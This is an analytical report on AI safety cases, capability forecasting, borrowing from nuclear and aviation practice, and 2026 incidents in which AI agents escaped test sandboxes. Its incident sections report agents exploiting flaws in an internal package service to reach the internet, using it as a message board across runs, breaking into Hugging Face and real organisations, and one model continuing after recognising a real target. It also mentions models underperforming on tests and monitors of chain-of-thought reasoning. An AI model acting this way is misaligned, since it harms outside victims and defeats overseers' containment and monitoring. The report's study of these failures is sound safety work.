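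An inability argument is an argument that a model could not carry out a dangerous task even if it tried and nothing stopped it. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) distinguishes direct arguments, which rest on tests of the task itself, from indirect ones, which rest on tests of a skill that the task requires.

Google DeepMind published an indirect argument about its model Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025. It concerned scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

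1. To cause severe harm by scheming, a model needs to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans, and it needs enough situational awareness, meaning knowledge of its own circumstances.
2. Tests show that the model lacks at least one of these abilities.
3. The model therefore can't cause severe harm by scheming.

If H stands for severe harm, S for stealth and A for situational awareness, the argument is:

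H → (S and A); not S or not A; therefore not H

Suppose the next model does well on both sets of tests. The second step is then false, so the conclusion no longer follows and the developer has lost its reason for thinking the model is safe. The model may still be harmless, because the first step is only that a model needs these abilities to cause harm, not that having them is enough.

The outside reviewers also doubted the first step. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and its release required no stealth. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after installing faulty code that sent over four million orders in 45 minutes. Both cases show that a very harmful change can get past ordinary checks, although both were accidents and Knight Capital's loss was below the $1 billion threshold the reviewers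 chose for severe harm.

DeepMind assumes that if a model stays below an alert threshold, any model the company develops before the next regular test will also be safe in that respect. The reviewers are concerned that the company is meanwhile trying to improve some of the abilities that the argument relies on the model lacking, because those abilities make the product more useful. The reviewers want each safety case to state how long it is valid and what observations would invalidate it.

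A direct argument can stop being valid in the same way. In the hypothetical case below, a developer gives two successive models 50 attempts each to break into a simulated company network.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Result | No successes | 6 successes |
| Claim | It can't break in | It can break in, but safeguards stop people from using it to do so |
| Evidence needed | Capability tests | Tests of refusals, monitoring, access controls and security against theft |
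| What would end the claim | A more capable model or better tools | A way round the safeguards, or theft of the model |

The old model's record is weaker evidence than it looks. After 50 failed attempts, one can be 95% confident only that each attempt has less than about a 6% chance of success. If the true chance were 5%, an attacker who made 20 independent attempts would have a 64% chance of getting in at least once.

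Repeating the same test on the new model won't restore the inability argument, so the developer now has to argue that something will prevent the model from causing a catastrophe. This is called a control argument. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives sample wording for one, in which the developer claims that the system could cause serious harm but is restricted from doing so, that nobody will modify it to remove the restriction, and that nobody will steal its weights. Each claim needs its own evidence, most of which the inability argument didn't require, so the developer should start collecting that evidence before the inability argument fails.

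A developer may also have to switch from an inability argument to another argument before any test shows the dangerous ability, simply because it is no longer sure that the model lacks that ability. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) gives Claude Opus 4 as an example of inability arguments becoming less viable. As a precaution, Anthropic used level 3 safeguards for that model because its abilities in areas related to biological, chemical and nuclear weapons had improved.

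*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) examines this change in detail. It adds control mechanisms and other safeguards to DeepMind's argument. With these additions, many objections that would defeat the inability argument alone matter less, and the paper argues that there is a strong case for removing the inability part altogether. The new version has its own weaknesses. For example, it bars the company's safety and cybersecurity teams from using the AI agent, but someone might break that rule unnoticed.

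Evidence about safeguards can also go out of date. A monitor might read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, and flag anything suspicious. If the next model's written reasoning reveals less about what it is doing, the same monitor will miss more. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) gives such obscure reasoning as an example of a risk that managers should consider before developing a new type of model.

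### How quickly the evidence expires

METR measures AI progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that the model can complete about half the time. During 2026 the best models reached the limits of METR's tests, and by May METR considered any estimate above 16 hours unreliable. In November it released results from a new version of the tests. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that abilities useful for AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

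In METR's original results, the time horizon doubled every four months, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that in the new version the doubling time is 3.6 months and the best models' horizon is about a working week.

These figures give a rough idea of how long an inability argument might last. If h is a model's current time horizon, L is the length of the dangerous task and D is the doubling time, then later models will reach the task after:

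D × log₂(L/h)

If a model's horizon is 5 hours and a dangerous task takes 40, the horizon has to double three times to reach the length of the task. At four months per doubling, the argument holds for a year. Doubling the safety margin adds only four months.

The same reasoning shows where to set an alert threshold if the developer tests only at fixed intervals, as DeepMind does. With I as the time between tests, the threshold should be no higher than:

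L / 2^(I/D)

For the 40-hour task and tests every six months, the threshold is about 14 hours. If progress sped up so that the horizon doubled every two months, the threshold would have to fall to 5 hours.

Both formulas could be too optimistic, because an attacker may be satisfied with a success rate well below half. They could also be too pessimistic if Naam is right, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, that tests of this sort greatly exaggerate what models can do in real work. He cites internal data from OpenAI and Google showing much shorter horizons. OpenAI's internal horizon at an 80% success rate also grew much more slowly between June and October than forecasts based on METR's chart predicted.

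Results from METR's new tasks give Naam some support. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An inability argument may therefore last longer if the dangerous task needs good judgment about messy situations. But models have improved quickly at tasks with results that are easy to check, and a program can easily check whether someone has broken into a computer.

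OpenAI's own ratings of its models' hacking abilities changed almost as quickly as the formula suggests. The company first treated a model as "High" risk in February 2026 and rated another "Critical" in September, so an annual review could have missed both changes.

Anthropic provides another example. It has set a threshold for when AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic said in August 2026 that it didn't believe its models had reached this threshold. METR then examined the company's data for 11 weeks and estimated that by October Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before.

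Anthropic's own estimates of the increase in speed rose during those weeks. The documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 gave 1.5 times or more, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, and the figure for Claude Haiku 5.5 was 1.7 times. METR calculated 1.9 times from benchmark scores. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not yet released.

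These estimates are too uncertain to show when, or even whether, Anthropic crossed its threshold. METR's estimate of 1.9 has a margin of error from 1.5 to 2.8, which includes both earlier figures. The benchmarks cover tasks that are easy to check, and progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Even so, Anthropic's August statement was in serious doubt within three months. A developer's inability arguments will last half as long if its progress doubles in speed.

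### Are nuclear power and aviation good models for AI?

People who want AI companies to copy the older industries usually mean copying their management practices. A company can put someone in charge of safety, report its accidents and invite outside reviewers, whatever it makes. Özcan compared nuclear power, aviation, food and pharmaceuticals and found common features in how they manage risk, although their technologies differ greatly. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) similarly suggests that AI developers should adopt safety cases, partly because several safety-critical industries already use them.

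*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. Many are about weapons and treaties, but one group deals with domestic safety regulation and is fairly optimistic. Proposals in this group include requiring developers to show that risks stay below set limits, giving one outside body a clear mandate to audit developers, and deciding in advance which incidents they must report.

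Hatz also lists the common objections. AI is software that spreads easily and is hard to monitor, private companies lead its development, progress is very fast, and there is less agreement about the danger than there was after Hiroshima. She replies that an analogy can be useful even when the two technologies differ, because it can supply concepts, help people avoid policies that failed, and make ambitious proposals easier to discuss. This is a good defence of studying nuclear history, but it doesn't show that any particular safety procedure will work for AI. The optimistic works are mostly proposals, which are weak evidence until someone has tried them.

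Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer at the AI Now Institute, is the best-known critic of how AI companies borrow from these industries. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue that developers have adopted terms such as "safety case" without the conditions that gave them meaning. In a nuclear plant, a safety case shows that a system, in a stated use, meets a risk limit that society has already accepted. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who pioneered this kind of analysis, suggested an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people. AI has no such agreed limit, so developers choose their own.

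They also object to testing a model's general abilities. Aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, and there is no certificate for vehicles in general. In their view, puzzle-solving tests can't show that a model is fit to select military targets. The podcast *Computer Says Kill* presents Khlaaf's similar criticism of AI "safety benchmarks".

Khlaaf and Myers West want regulators and armed forces to enforce the older methods properly for AI, one use at a time. This would work well for a hospital or an army that wants to use a model for a known purpose. It is less helpful when the danger comes from a criminal using a chatbot in a way its developer never intended. Testing whether the model can help with a cyberattack gives some evidence about that danger, even though it doesn't meet the traditional definition of a safety test. Khlaaf and Myers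 West accept that capability tests can be useful when combined with systematic thinking about safety.

One reply to the demand for measured failure rates is that the nuclear industry didn't have good ones at first either. Khlaaf's own later paper, *Fission for Algorithms* (Guerra and Khlaaf, 2025), provides evidence for this in its description of the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, the first to estimate the probability of severe reactor accidents. Its equipment data were very uncertain, and it overlooked causes such as earthquakes and ageing parts. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission moved away from the study in 1979, but the study had already started a lasting shift towards measuring risk.

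The nuclear industry could improve its figures because the same reactors ran for decades, and Verma and Williams attribute their safe operation partly to extensive trial and error over that time. AI developers may not be able to improve their figures in the same way, because those that replace their models every few months have far less time to learn how often any of them fails. Navaie therefore suggests borrowing aviation's principle that worse and less reversible potential failures call for stronger evidence of safety, rather than its one-in-a-billion target.

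Feakins and colleagues agree with Khlaaf that AI companies have borrowed safety cases badly, but they think the underlying methods suit any technology. They mainly object that AI developers mostly argue for safety at release, by citing tests that found no serious problem. Aircraft engineers also rely on decisions made throughout the design. Evidence about such decisions might stay valid longer than a test result, since a developer can filter dangerous material out of the training data for every new model. But AI developers don't specify in advance everything a model will learn, so a careful process gives them less assurance than it gives an aircraft manufacturer.

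Independent review seems the practice most likely to work for both old and new technologies. The outside reviewers of DeepMind's safety case found gaps in it using a general method that did not require failure rates. Six people spent about a day a week on the review for three months, a small effort compared with developing a model. Yet independent review seems rare. Navaie checked ten papers on AI alignment and found that none cited an independent check of its central claim, although nine discussed their limitations. This finding is only a rough guide, because the sample was small and only one person coded it.

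The debate is therefore mainly about two things AI might borrow. Management processes can carry over because they don't depend on how a model works, but numerical targets and failure rates need supporting data first. Even a process that carries over can do little good, as with certification in the chemical industry.

### Six questions to ask before reusing a practice

The four conditions and this debate suggest a simple way to check whether a practice will still work on the next model. The table applies this check to incident reporting, a fixed capability test and staged release, in which a developer gives a model to a small group first and then gradually to everyone else.

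| Question | Incident reporting | Fixed capability test | Staged release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can it work without knowing how the model works? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does it still work when people use the model differently? | Yes | No, the tasks stay the same | Partly, as early users may be unusual |
| Can it reveal problems that nobody expected? | Yes, if someone notices them | Rarely | Yes, if they are common |
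| Is it hard to evade? | No, companies can keep quiet | No, a model may underperform | No, attackers can wait |
| Will anyone know when it stops working? | Not always, as few reports may mean few incidents or little reporting | Only if models reach the top score | Not always, as serious failures may be rare |
| Can the developer repeat it for each model? | Yes | Yes, at some cost | Yes, if it accepts the delay |

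Incident reporting carries over best from one model to the next. The reporting system can stay the same, provided that companies agree on what counts as an incident and have a reason to report it. Some lessons in the reports last longer than others. A report of an agent escaping from a test environment will still be useful if the next agent runs in the same environment, but a report about one model's strange answers may not apply to its successor.

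Developers can easily repeat a fixed capability test on a new model, but success is stronger evidence than failure. A model that succeeds at a dangerous task can do it, while one that fails may lack the ability, may have underperformed, or may have needed better tools. Developers can therefore reuse an old test to detect a dangerous ability, but they need new and harder tests before they can rely on a failure to show that the model lacks it.

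Staged release lets a developer find common problems while few people are exposed to them, but it is much less useful for finding rare ones. If early users complete 10,000 sessions without a serious incident, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, 10 million sessions after full release would produce about 3,000 incidents. Staged release also can't protect against a model that is dangerous inside the company. The most capable models in METR's study of Anthropic were all unreleased, and the company's staff were already using the best of them.

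## Containing AI agents in tests, and the risk of shared flaws

Developers often test a model with some of its safeguards switched off to find out what it can do. During such a test, the sandbox around the model is the main protection for people outside it. Reactors and microbiology laboratories also rely on containment, but an AI agent, unlike radioactive material or microbes, can search for a way out.

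### Physical barriers and computing barriers

A reactor's containment building is a shell of steel or thick concrete that holds in steam and radioactive gas if the reactor's pipes burst. Engineers test it by sealing it, pumping in air to the pressure they expect in an accident, and measuring how much leaks out. A typical limit is about 0.1% of the air per day. They test valves and hatches separately and more often.

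A biosafety level 4 laboratory, the strictest kind, keeps its air pressure below that of the surrounding rooms so air leaks inwards. It filters the air it releases and sterilises its waste. Staff monitor the pressure continuously and regularly test the filters with a fine mist of particles.

| | Reactor building | Level 4 laboratory | Sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it holds in | Steam and radioactive gas | Dangerous microbes | An AI agent's programs and network traffic |
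| How people test it | Pressurise it and measure the leak | Monitor air pressure and test filters | Try forbidden connections and attempt to break out |
| Common weaknesses | Open valves and worn seals | Staff mistakes and worn equipment | Wrong settings and flaws in connected software |
| What the contents can do | Leak through a hole | Leak out or infect staff | Search for holes and make new ones |

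A test of a sandbox goes out of date faster than a test of a containment building, because concrete changes slowly and an engineer can open a network by changing one setting. An AI agent could also find an unknown flaw in the sandbox and use it to create an opening, whereas gas can only leak through openings that already exist. An air test therefore shows fairly well how a building will hold steam, but a sandbox that held one model may not hold a more capable one.

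All three barriers need openings for everyday work, and those openings are often the weak points. At Three Mile Island in 1979, the containment building held, but some radioactive material reached a neighbouring building through pipes that carried water out during normal operation. A sandbox has similar openings, because an agent usually needs software and data from outside.

### What happened in the 2026 tests

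In July 2026 OpenAI was testing whether its agents could exploit security flaws in software. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a research model the company never meant to release. They had no direct internet connection, but they could get software packages from a service on OpenAI's internal network. On 8 July, agents began using previously unknown flaws in that service to reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, looking for answers to their test.

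The agents had turned the package service into a message board, so those in separate runs could use one another's discoveries. Some of the tasks may have been impossible. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another.

OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warnings, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In late May an internal team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June staff traced a security alert to the test but advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 5 July they found that agents had taken control of the package service, so they took it offline and blocked the known flaws. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July, and agents found another way out the next day. On 20 July OpenAI connected its agents with the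 Hugging Face break-in, which Hugging Face had made public four days earlier.

OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July, and two days later Anthropic began searching its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations, starting in April. The runs involved test environments from Irregular, a contractor that several developers use. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

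In the first incident, Claude Opus 4.7 had to attack a fictional company that shared its name with a real website. The model got into a database with several hundred rows of real data and carried on after recognising that the target was real. In the second, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, one of them at a security company. In the third, an unreleased model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, but stopped once it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic says this is consistent with newer models behaving better, but that three uncontrolled cases can't establish it.

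Six runs in 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500. At that rate, a batch of 5,000 runs would have about a 19% chance of at least one break-in. The rate in the faulty environments was probably higher, because the total includes Anthropic's other cyber tests. Irregular typically runs at least thousands of simulations before a model's release, according to its *Addressing Recent Incidents*, so even a rare failure is likely to happen eventually.

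### Which developers shared a flaw

The evidence is strongest for Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic notified Irregular on 27 July, and Irregular told OpenAI about a similar case two days later. *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the same combination of errors, a network that was open by mistake and a fictional target that shared its name with a real website. Irregular confirms that this incident involved several of its customers.

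Martin (2026) reports in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* that Meta also confirmed its case involved Irregular. Irregular told Martin that all three developers had encountered "the exact same evaluation-environment issue", but declined to say whether the issue had affected other clients.

Irregular traces the problem to a single test scenario, which doesn't quite match Anthropic's account of three incidents, each in a different scenario. Only one of the incidents depended on the duplicated name, so the open network seems to have affected more tests than the naming mistake did.

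The evidence linking Google to the faulty environment is weaker. ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of 'misconfigurations'* reported that Irregular's website listed Google as a customer. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a security company's co-founder, says Google took about four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model in May. Neither fact shows that Google's agents used the environment. ITPro also reported that every incident revealed so far involved Irregular, but the Hugging Face attack came from OpenAI's own environment.

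AISI, the UK institute that wrote the Inspect testing software, had a separate incident in late July. It had deliberately given agents internet access so that they would have the same tools as a real attacker, but hadn't told them clearly how they were allowed to use it. AISI's *Incident Report* says agents took sustained action against real people and organisations. Two of the 19 events involved GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest involved another developer's model. Reuters names Claude Mythos 5 as a model that took unauthorised actions in AISI's tests.

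| Incident | Who ran the environment | Internet access | Developers whose models were involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | OpenAI | Blocked, but agents found unknown flaws | OpenAI |
| Real targets mistaken for fictional ones | Irregular | Open by mistake | Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta |
| UK government tests | AISI | Open on purpose | OpenAI and Anthropic |

Only the second row shows one flaw affecting several developers. That flaw was also the easiest to detect, because a tester could have found it by trying to reach an outside website from the sandbox before starting. The same check would not have revealed the unknown flaws in OpenAI's package service.

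### How one mistake defeats several barriers

Anthropic appeared to have at least three protections in its tests with Irregular. The network was supposed to be closed, the models had been trained to behave safely, and staff could review the records. The mistaken belief that the network was closed weakened all three. Anthropic told the models they were in a simulation, which made them more likely to treat a real company as part of the exercise, and staff had less reason to look for real victims.

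This was a common-cause failure, like the loss of both guidance units on Ariane 5. Analysts of nuclear plants have estimated the effect of such failures with the beta-factor model since the 1970s. Suppose that two barriers each fail with probability p, and that a share β of those failures comes from a cause that defeats both. The chance that both fail is:

((1 − β)p)² + βp

The first term covers separate failures that happen to coincide, and the second covers shared failures. If each barrier fails 1 time in 100 and the failures are independent, β is zero and both barriers fail together 1 time in 10,000. If 10% of failures are shared, β is 0.1 and the probability that both fail is 0.000081 + 0.001, or about 1 in 1,000.

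Adding a third barrier with the same weakness hardly helps, because the shared failures still occur 1 time in 1,000. With two barriers, cutting β from 10% to 1% would reduce the chance that both fail to about 1 in 5,000. A developer can therefore gain more by making two barriers less alike than by adding another similar one.

Nuclear analysts estimate β from records of equipment failures. IEC 61508, the standard for electronic safety systems, includes a checklist that covers how far components are separated and how much their designs differ. Nobody has enough records to estimate β well for AI sandboxes. A new model can also be better at finding flaws in every barrier at once, which raises p for all of them.

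### Independent programmers who made the same mistakes

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson used software to test whether having separate teams build the barriers would make β zero. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification for a simple missile-defence problem, without working together. Each program had to pass 200 tests before entering the experiment, and Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million inputs.

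Most of the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 got more than 99.9% of the inputs right. But on 1,255 inputs, at least two programs failed together, about ten times as often as their individual failure rates would predict if failures were independent. On some inputs, as many as eight failed. Programs from different universities failed together too, so shared teaching can't fully explain it. Some parts of the problem were harder, and several programmers went wrong in the same places.

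Using different programs still helped. In later work on the same experiment, Knight and Leveson reported that groups of three programs deciding by majority vote failed about 19 times less often on average than single programs. The programmers were students working on one small problem, so the exact figures may not apply to professional teams. But the experiment is good evidence that separate development doesn't guarantee independent failures. Similarly, two AI developers that build their own sandboxes may both overlook that a harmless-looking internal service can give an agent access to the internet.

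### What developers gain and lose by sharing an environment

Suppose four developers each need a test environment, and any environment has a 5% chance of containing a serious flaw. The table compares four independent environments with one that all four developers share.

| | Four separate environments | One shared environment |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of developers affected | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Chance that at least one is affected | 18.5% | 5% |
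| Chance that all four are affected | About 6 in a million | 5% |

Sharing doesn't change the average number of developers affected, but it makes failures less frequent and means each one affects more developers at once. This matters if simultaneous failures are harder to deal with, or if governments and customers rely on the same tests to judge all four developers.

A shared environment also gives more people a chance to notice the flaw. If each developer has a 30% chance of spotting it in a given month, and the chances are independent, the chance that at least one spots it is 76%. Once someone does, a single repair can protect all four. The developers can also put more work into one shared environment than into each of four separate ones, which may lower the 5%. To get these benefits, they have to tell one another what they find and agree on who will pay for repairs.

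In 2007, for example, foot-and-mouth virus escaped from a site at Pirbright in southern England, where a government-funded research institute and a private vaccine company shared drains. Investigators concluded that the virus had probably leaked from the ageing drains. The site's users had known for years that the drains needed work but hadn't settled who would pay for it.

### Remedies from other industries

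One remedy is to use different designs for the same job. After Three Mile Island, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission required containment isolation systems to respond to more than one kind of warning signal. The Airbus A320 has two types of flight-control computer with different processors, and separate teams wrote their software. Airbus had to develop and certify both types, and it has to maintain both.

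For AI, the cost of a second design depends heavily on the number of developers. In the earlier hypothetical example, 20 users of one procedure pay 1.0 million each. If they split evenly between two designs, each pays 1.5 million, which is still less than the 2 million for a bespoke procedure. With only 4 developers, the same split raises each developer's cost from 3.0 million to 5.5 million. A cheaper compromise is to share most of the environment but use two different network controls, so that a single mistake is less likely to defeat both.

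Independent checking takes less work than a second design. Before every test, a person who didn't build the environment could try to connect to the internet, without relying on the builder's description of how it works. Irregular now recommends reviewing environments before each run, partly because someone may register a real website under a fictional company's name after the scenario is written. Trying to connect may take minutes, but Irregular usually has only 48 to 72 hours to complete its tests, so a thorough review could delay a release.

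Aviation regulators respond to a flaw in a shared design by issuing an airworthiness directive, which orders every operator of that type of aircraft to carry out specific inspections or fixes. Complying can be very expensive. After two battery failures in January 2013, regulators grounded all 50 Boeing 787s in service for about three months. But the orders could reach every operator, because regulators know who operates each aircraft.

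Developers have no equivalent list of who has used a particular test environment. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, an opinion column, proposes that contracts cover the underlying test infrastructure as well as the particular job. If a contractor later finds a faulty setting, it should be able to tell each customer whether the fault affected that customer's tests. Recording the version and settings of each test would take little work compared with searching 141,006 runs afterwards.

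### What developers changed

Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests on 23 July and kept outside tests of unreleased models paused for several weeks. It had resumed them by 31 August. Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents* describes a new program that monitors for escape attempts and unexpected internet access. It can block an action before it happens, end the task and alert a person.

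OpenAI shut down the research model and began rebuilding its research environment so that risky programs run inside two separate layers of network control. It also expanded its monitoring of agents' written reasoning and actions, aiming to notify staff within 30 minutes of a worrying event. Staff are expected to pause the work if they can't rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes. OpenAI says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in. This is encouraging, but it is easier to design a monitor that catches an incident after the incident has happened.

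OpenAI is also developing tools that use its own models to look for holes in its barriers. These tools may find flaws much faster than people could. But if the attacking model shares blind spots with the model that helped build or check a barrier, both could miss the same flaw. An outside team using different methods would be a useful second check.

Irregular disabled the faulty test, increased its manual review and set up a team to challenge its own assumptions about containment. Semafor reported that Irregular had also cut off all internet access for the models it tests. This should prevent the same mistake, but Irregular argues that some tests need controlled access to be realistic, because real attackers use the internet. A test without internet access may underestimate what a model could do.

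AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and worked with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre on new controls. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it tightened internet access, added real-time monitoring and reassessed how it designs its tests. It had resumed most of its work by 1 October, after a pause of about two months. That is a long time to leave risky abilities untested when new models appear every few months.

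Anthropic thinks its models probably wouldn't have gone online if the prompt had stated which systems were off limits. But *Securing AI testing environments*, which the Australian government published in November, cautions against relying solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. The caution seems right, since Opus 4.7 continued its attack after recognising that its target was real. A clear prompt is still worth having as an extra protection, because it takes almost no effort to write.

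### Did the fixes reach anyone else?

In July, OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic's search, which led Irregular to warn OpenAI about a flaw that had affected its models too. The warning came only eight days after the disclosure. No rule required Anthropic to search, and it might have taken much longer to find the break-ins if OpenAI had disclosed nothing.

Repairs spread most easily through shared suppliers, even when the shared software created the weakness. When Irregular corrected its environment, it protected every customer that used it. OpenAI reported the flaws in its package service to JFrog, which makes the software, and worked with the company to test repairs that other customers could install.

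It is less clear whether controls that developers built for themselves have spread. Anthropic, OpenAI and AISI all tightened internet access and added monitoring, but each described its own version. They may have learned from one another's reports, but similar controls are weak evidence of that, because anyone responding to the same incidents would think of the same remedies. A published description also doesn't show that another developer has installed a control correctly.

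In August OpenAI promised to bring developers, testers and government institutes together to improve testing standards, and Irregular planned a white paper on safe methods. By mid-October AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) was also proposing to develop common practices with developers. US agencies published voluntary guidance the same month. It advises organisations to expect that agents will often find misconfigurations, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, and to check that monitors and shutdown controls work before restarting an agent, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

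Outsiders sometimes heard about incidents much later than other developers did. TechRadar's contributor counted about 30 cases that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October, roughly half of which reached an outside party. By his account, a false tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days, and OpenAI took 84 days to notify Australia of a breach. He sells security services, so he has an interest in stressing the danger to other companies. But a victim that doesn't know about a breach can't change its passwords or check what else the agent accessed.

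## Who writes and enforces common AI safety practice

After the 2026 incidents, AI developers shared warnings and fixes mostly voluntarily. A common safety practice is more dependable if somebody has the job of writing it, paying for it, checking that companies follow it and dealing with those that don't. Other industries have divided these jobs in several ways, and AI companies and governments now disagree about which to copy.

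### Four ways to divide the work

The table compares INPO, the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), the US brokerage industry's self-regulator FINRA, and a US state that enforces the ASME boiler code.

| | Who writes the rules | Who pays | Who inspects | What happens to a member that fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INPO | Its staff, with help from utilities | Utilities | INPO teams that include staff from other plants | A poor grade in front of other chief executives, dearer insurance and a warning to the NRC |
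| CAST | Airlines, manufacturers, unions and agencies | Its members, including the FAA | Nobody on CAST's behalf, though the FAA inspects airlines | Nothing from CAST, but the FAA can make a measure compulsory |
| FINRA | FINRA, with government approval | Brokerage firms | FINRA's own examiners | A fine, suspension or expulsion |
| State using the ASME code | Volunteers on ASME's committees | Their employers and buyers of the code | State or insurance inspectors | The owner can't legally run the boiler |

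AI companies discuss FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, more than the others. Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) describes it as a private nonprofit that makes and enforces rules for Wall Street, licenses the people who work there and resolves disputes. Federal law requires nearly every firm that sells securities to the public to join, so a firm that is expelled can no longer do so. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties.

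Even with these powers, FINRA may be too gentle. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, quotes a former head of enforcement who said its fines were too low and that some large firms found it cheaper to pay them occasionally than to comply. If complying costs C, and a firm that doesn't comply has a probability p of paying a fine F, complying saves money only when:

pF > C

If a safety measure costs 20 million and a firm that skips it has a 1 in 4 chance of being caught, the fine has to exceed 80 million to deter the firm from skipping it. FINRA gained the power to label high-risk firms "restricted", but it labelled none in the first year. A consultancy thought at least 13 firms qualified, though it advises law firms on securities disputes and may have an interest in finding fault.

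### The AI bodies so far

None of the main bodies working on frontier AI safety in the US and Britain can stop a company from releasing a model. European regulators have stronger powers, but the standards meant to support them are late.

| | Who writes the rules | Who pays | Who inspects | What happens to a company that fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Its staff and member companies | Member companies | Nobody | No known penalty |
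| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Government staff, as voluntary guidance | Taxpayers | CAISI, if the developer agrees | CAISI can't fine it or block a release |
| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | Government staff, as voluntary guidance | Taxpayers | AISI, if the developer agrees | AISI can't fine it or block a release |
| EU standards for high-risk AI | European standards committees | Mostly committee members' employers | The company itself or an approved outside body | Regulators can fine it or ban the product |
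| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Independent experts | The EU | The European Commission | The Commission can fine it for breaking the underlying law |

Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023. It mostly writes down what developers already do. For example, its *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes how companies test models for dangerous abilities, and presents this as a snapshot of current practice. The Forum's *Issue Brief* on safety tests acknowledges that the science of measuring AI safety is still immature. Accounts like these can save a newcomer time, but the Forum doesn't check whether its members follow the practices described.

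Voluntary promises have had mixed results. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts 20 companies that had agreed to publish a safety policy under commitments made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. By December 2025, 12 had done so, and the other eight faced no penalty.

CAISI tests models for the US government, but it has had trouble keeping a leader. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). According to Kahn, the administration had replaced its original choice because he once worked for Anthropic. Ruling out people for such ties makes it difficult to build a technical agency, because many of those who know how to test frontier models have worked for the companies that make them.

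AISI said in October that it hopes to establish good practice that could later inform formal standards, and that it doesn't want to impose requirements on developers. It listed among its partners a "Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence", which appears to be CAISI under a new name.

The European Union uses outside standards much as American states use the boiler code. Under its AI Act, two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, write technical standards for high-risk uses such as hiring and remote biometric identification. If a company follows a standard the European Commission has accepted, regulators must presume the company meets the matching legal duty. The Commission originally asked for these standards by April 2025, but the committees missed that date.

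The EU then postponed the legal duties for these uses from August 2026 to December 2027, according to Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*. Britain's national standards body, the British Standards Institution (BSI), also didn't yet have official approval to certify biometric systems, so the assessment scheme it launched in October was only a pilot.

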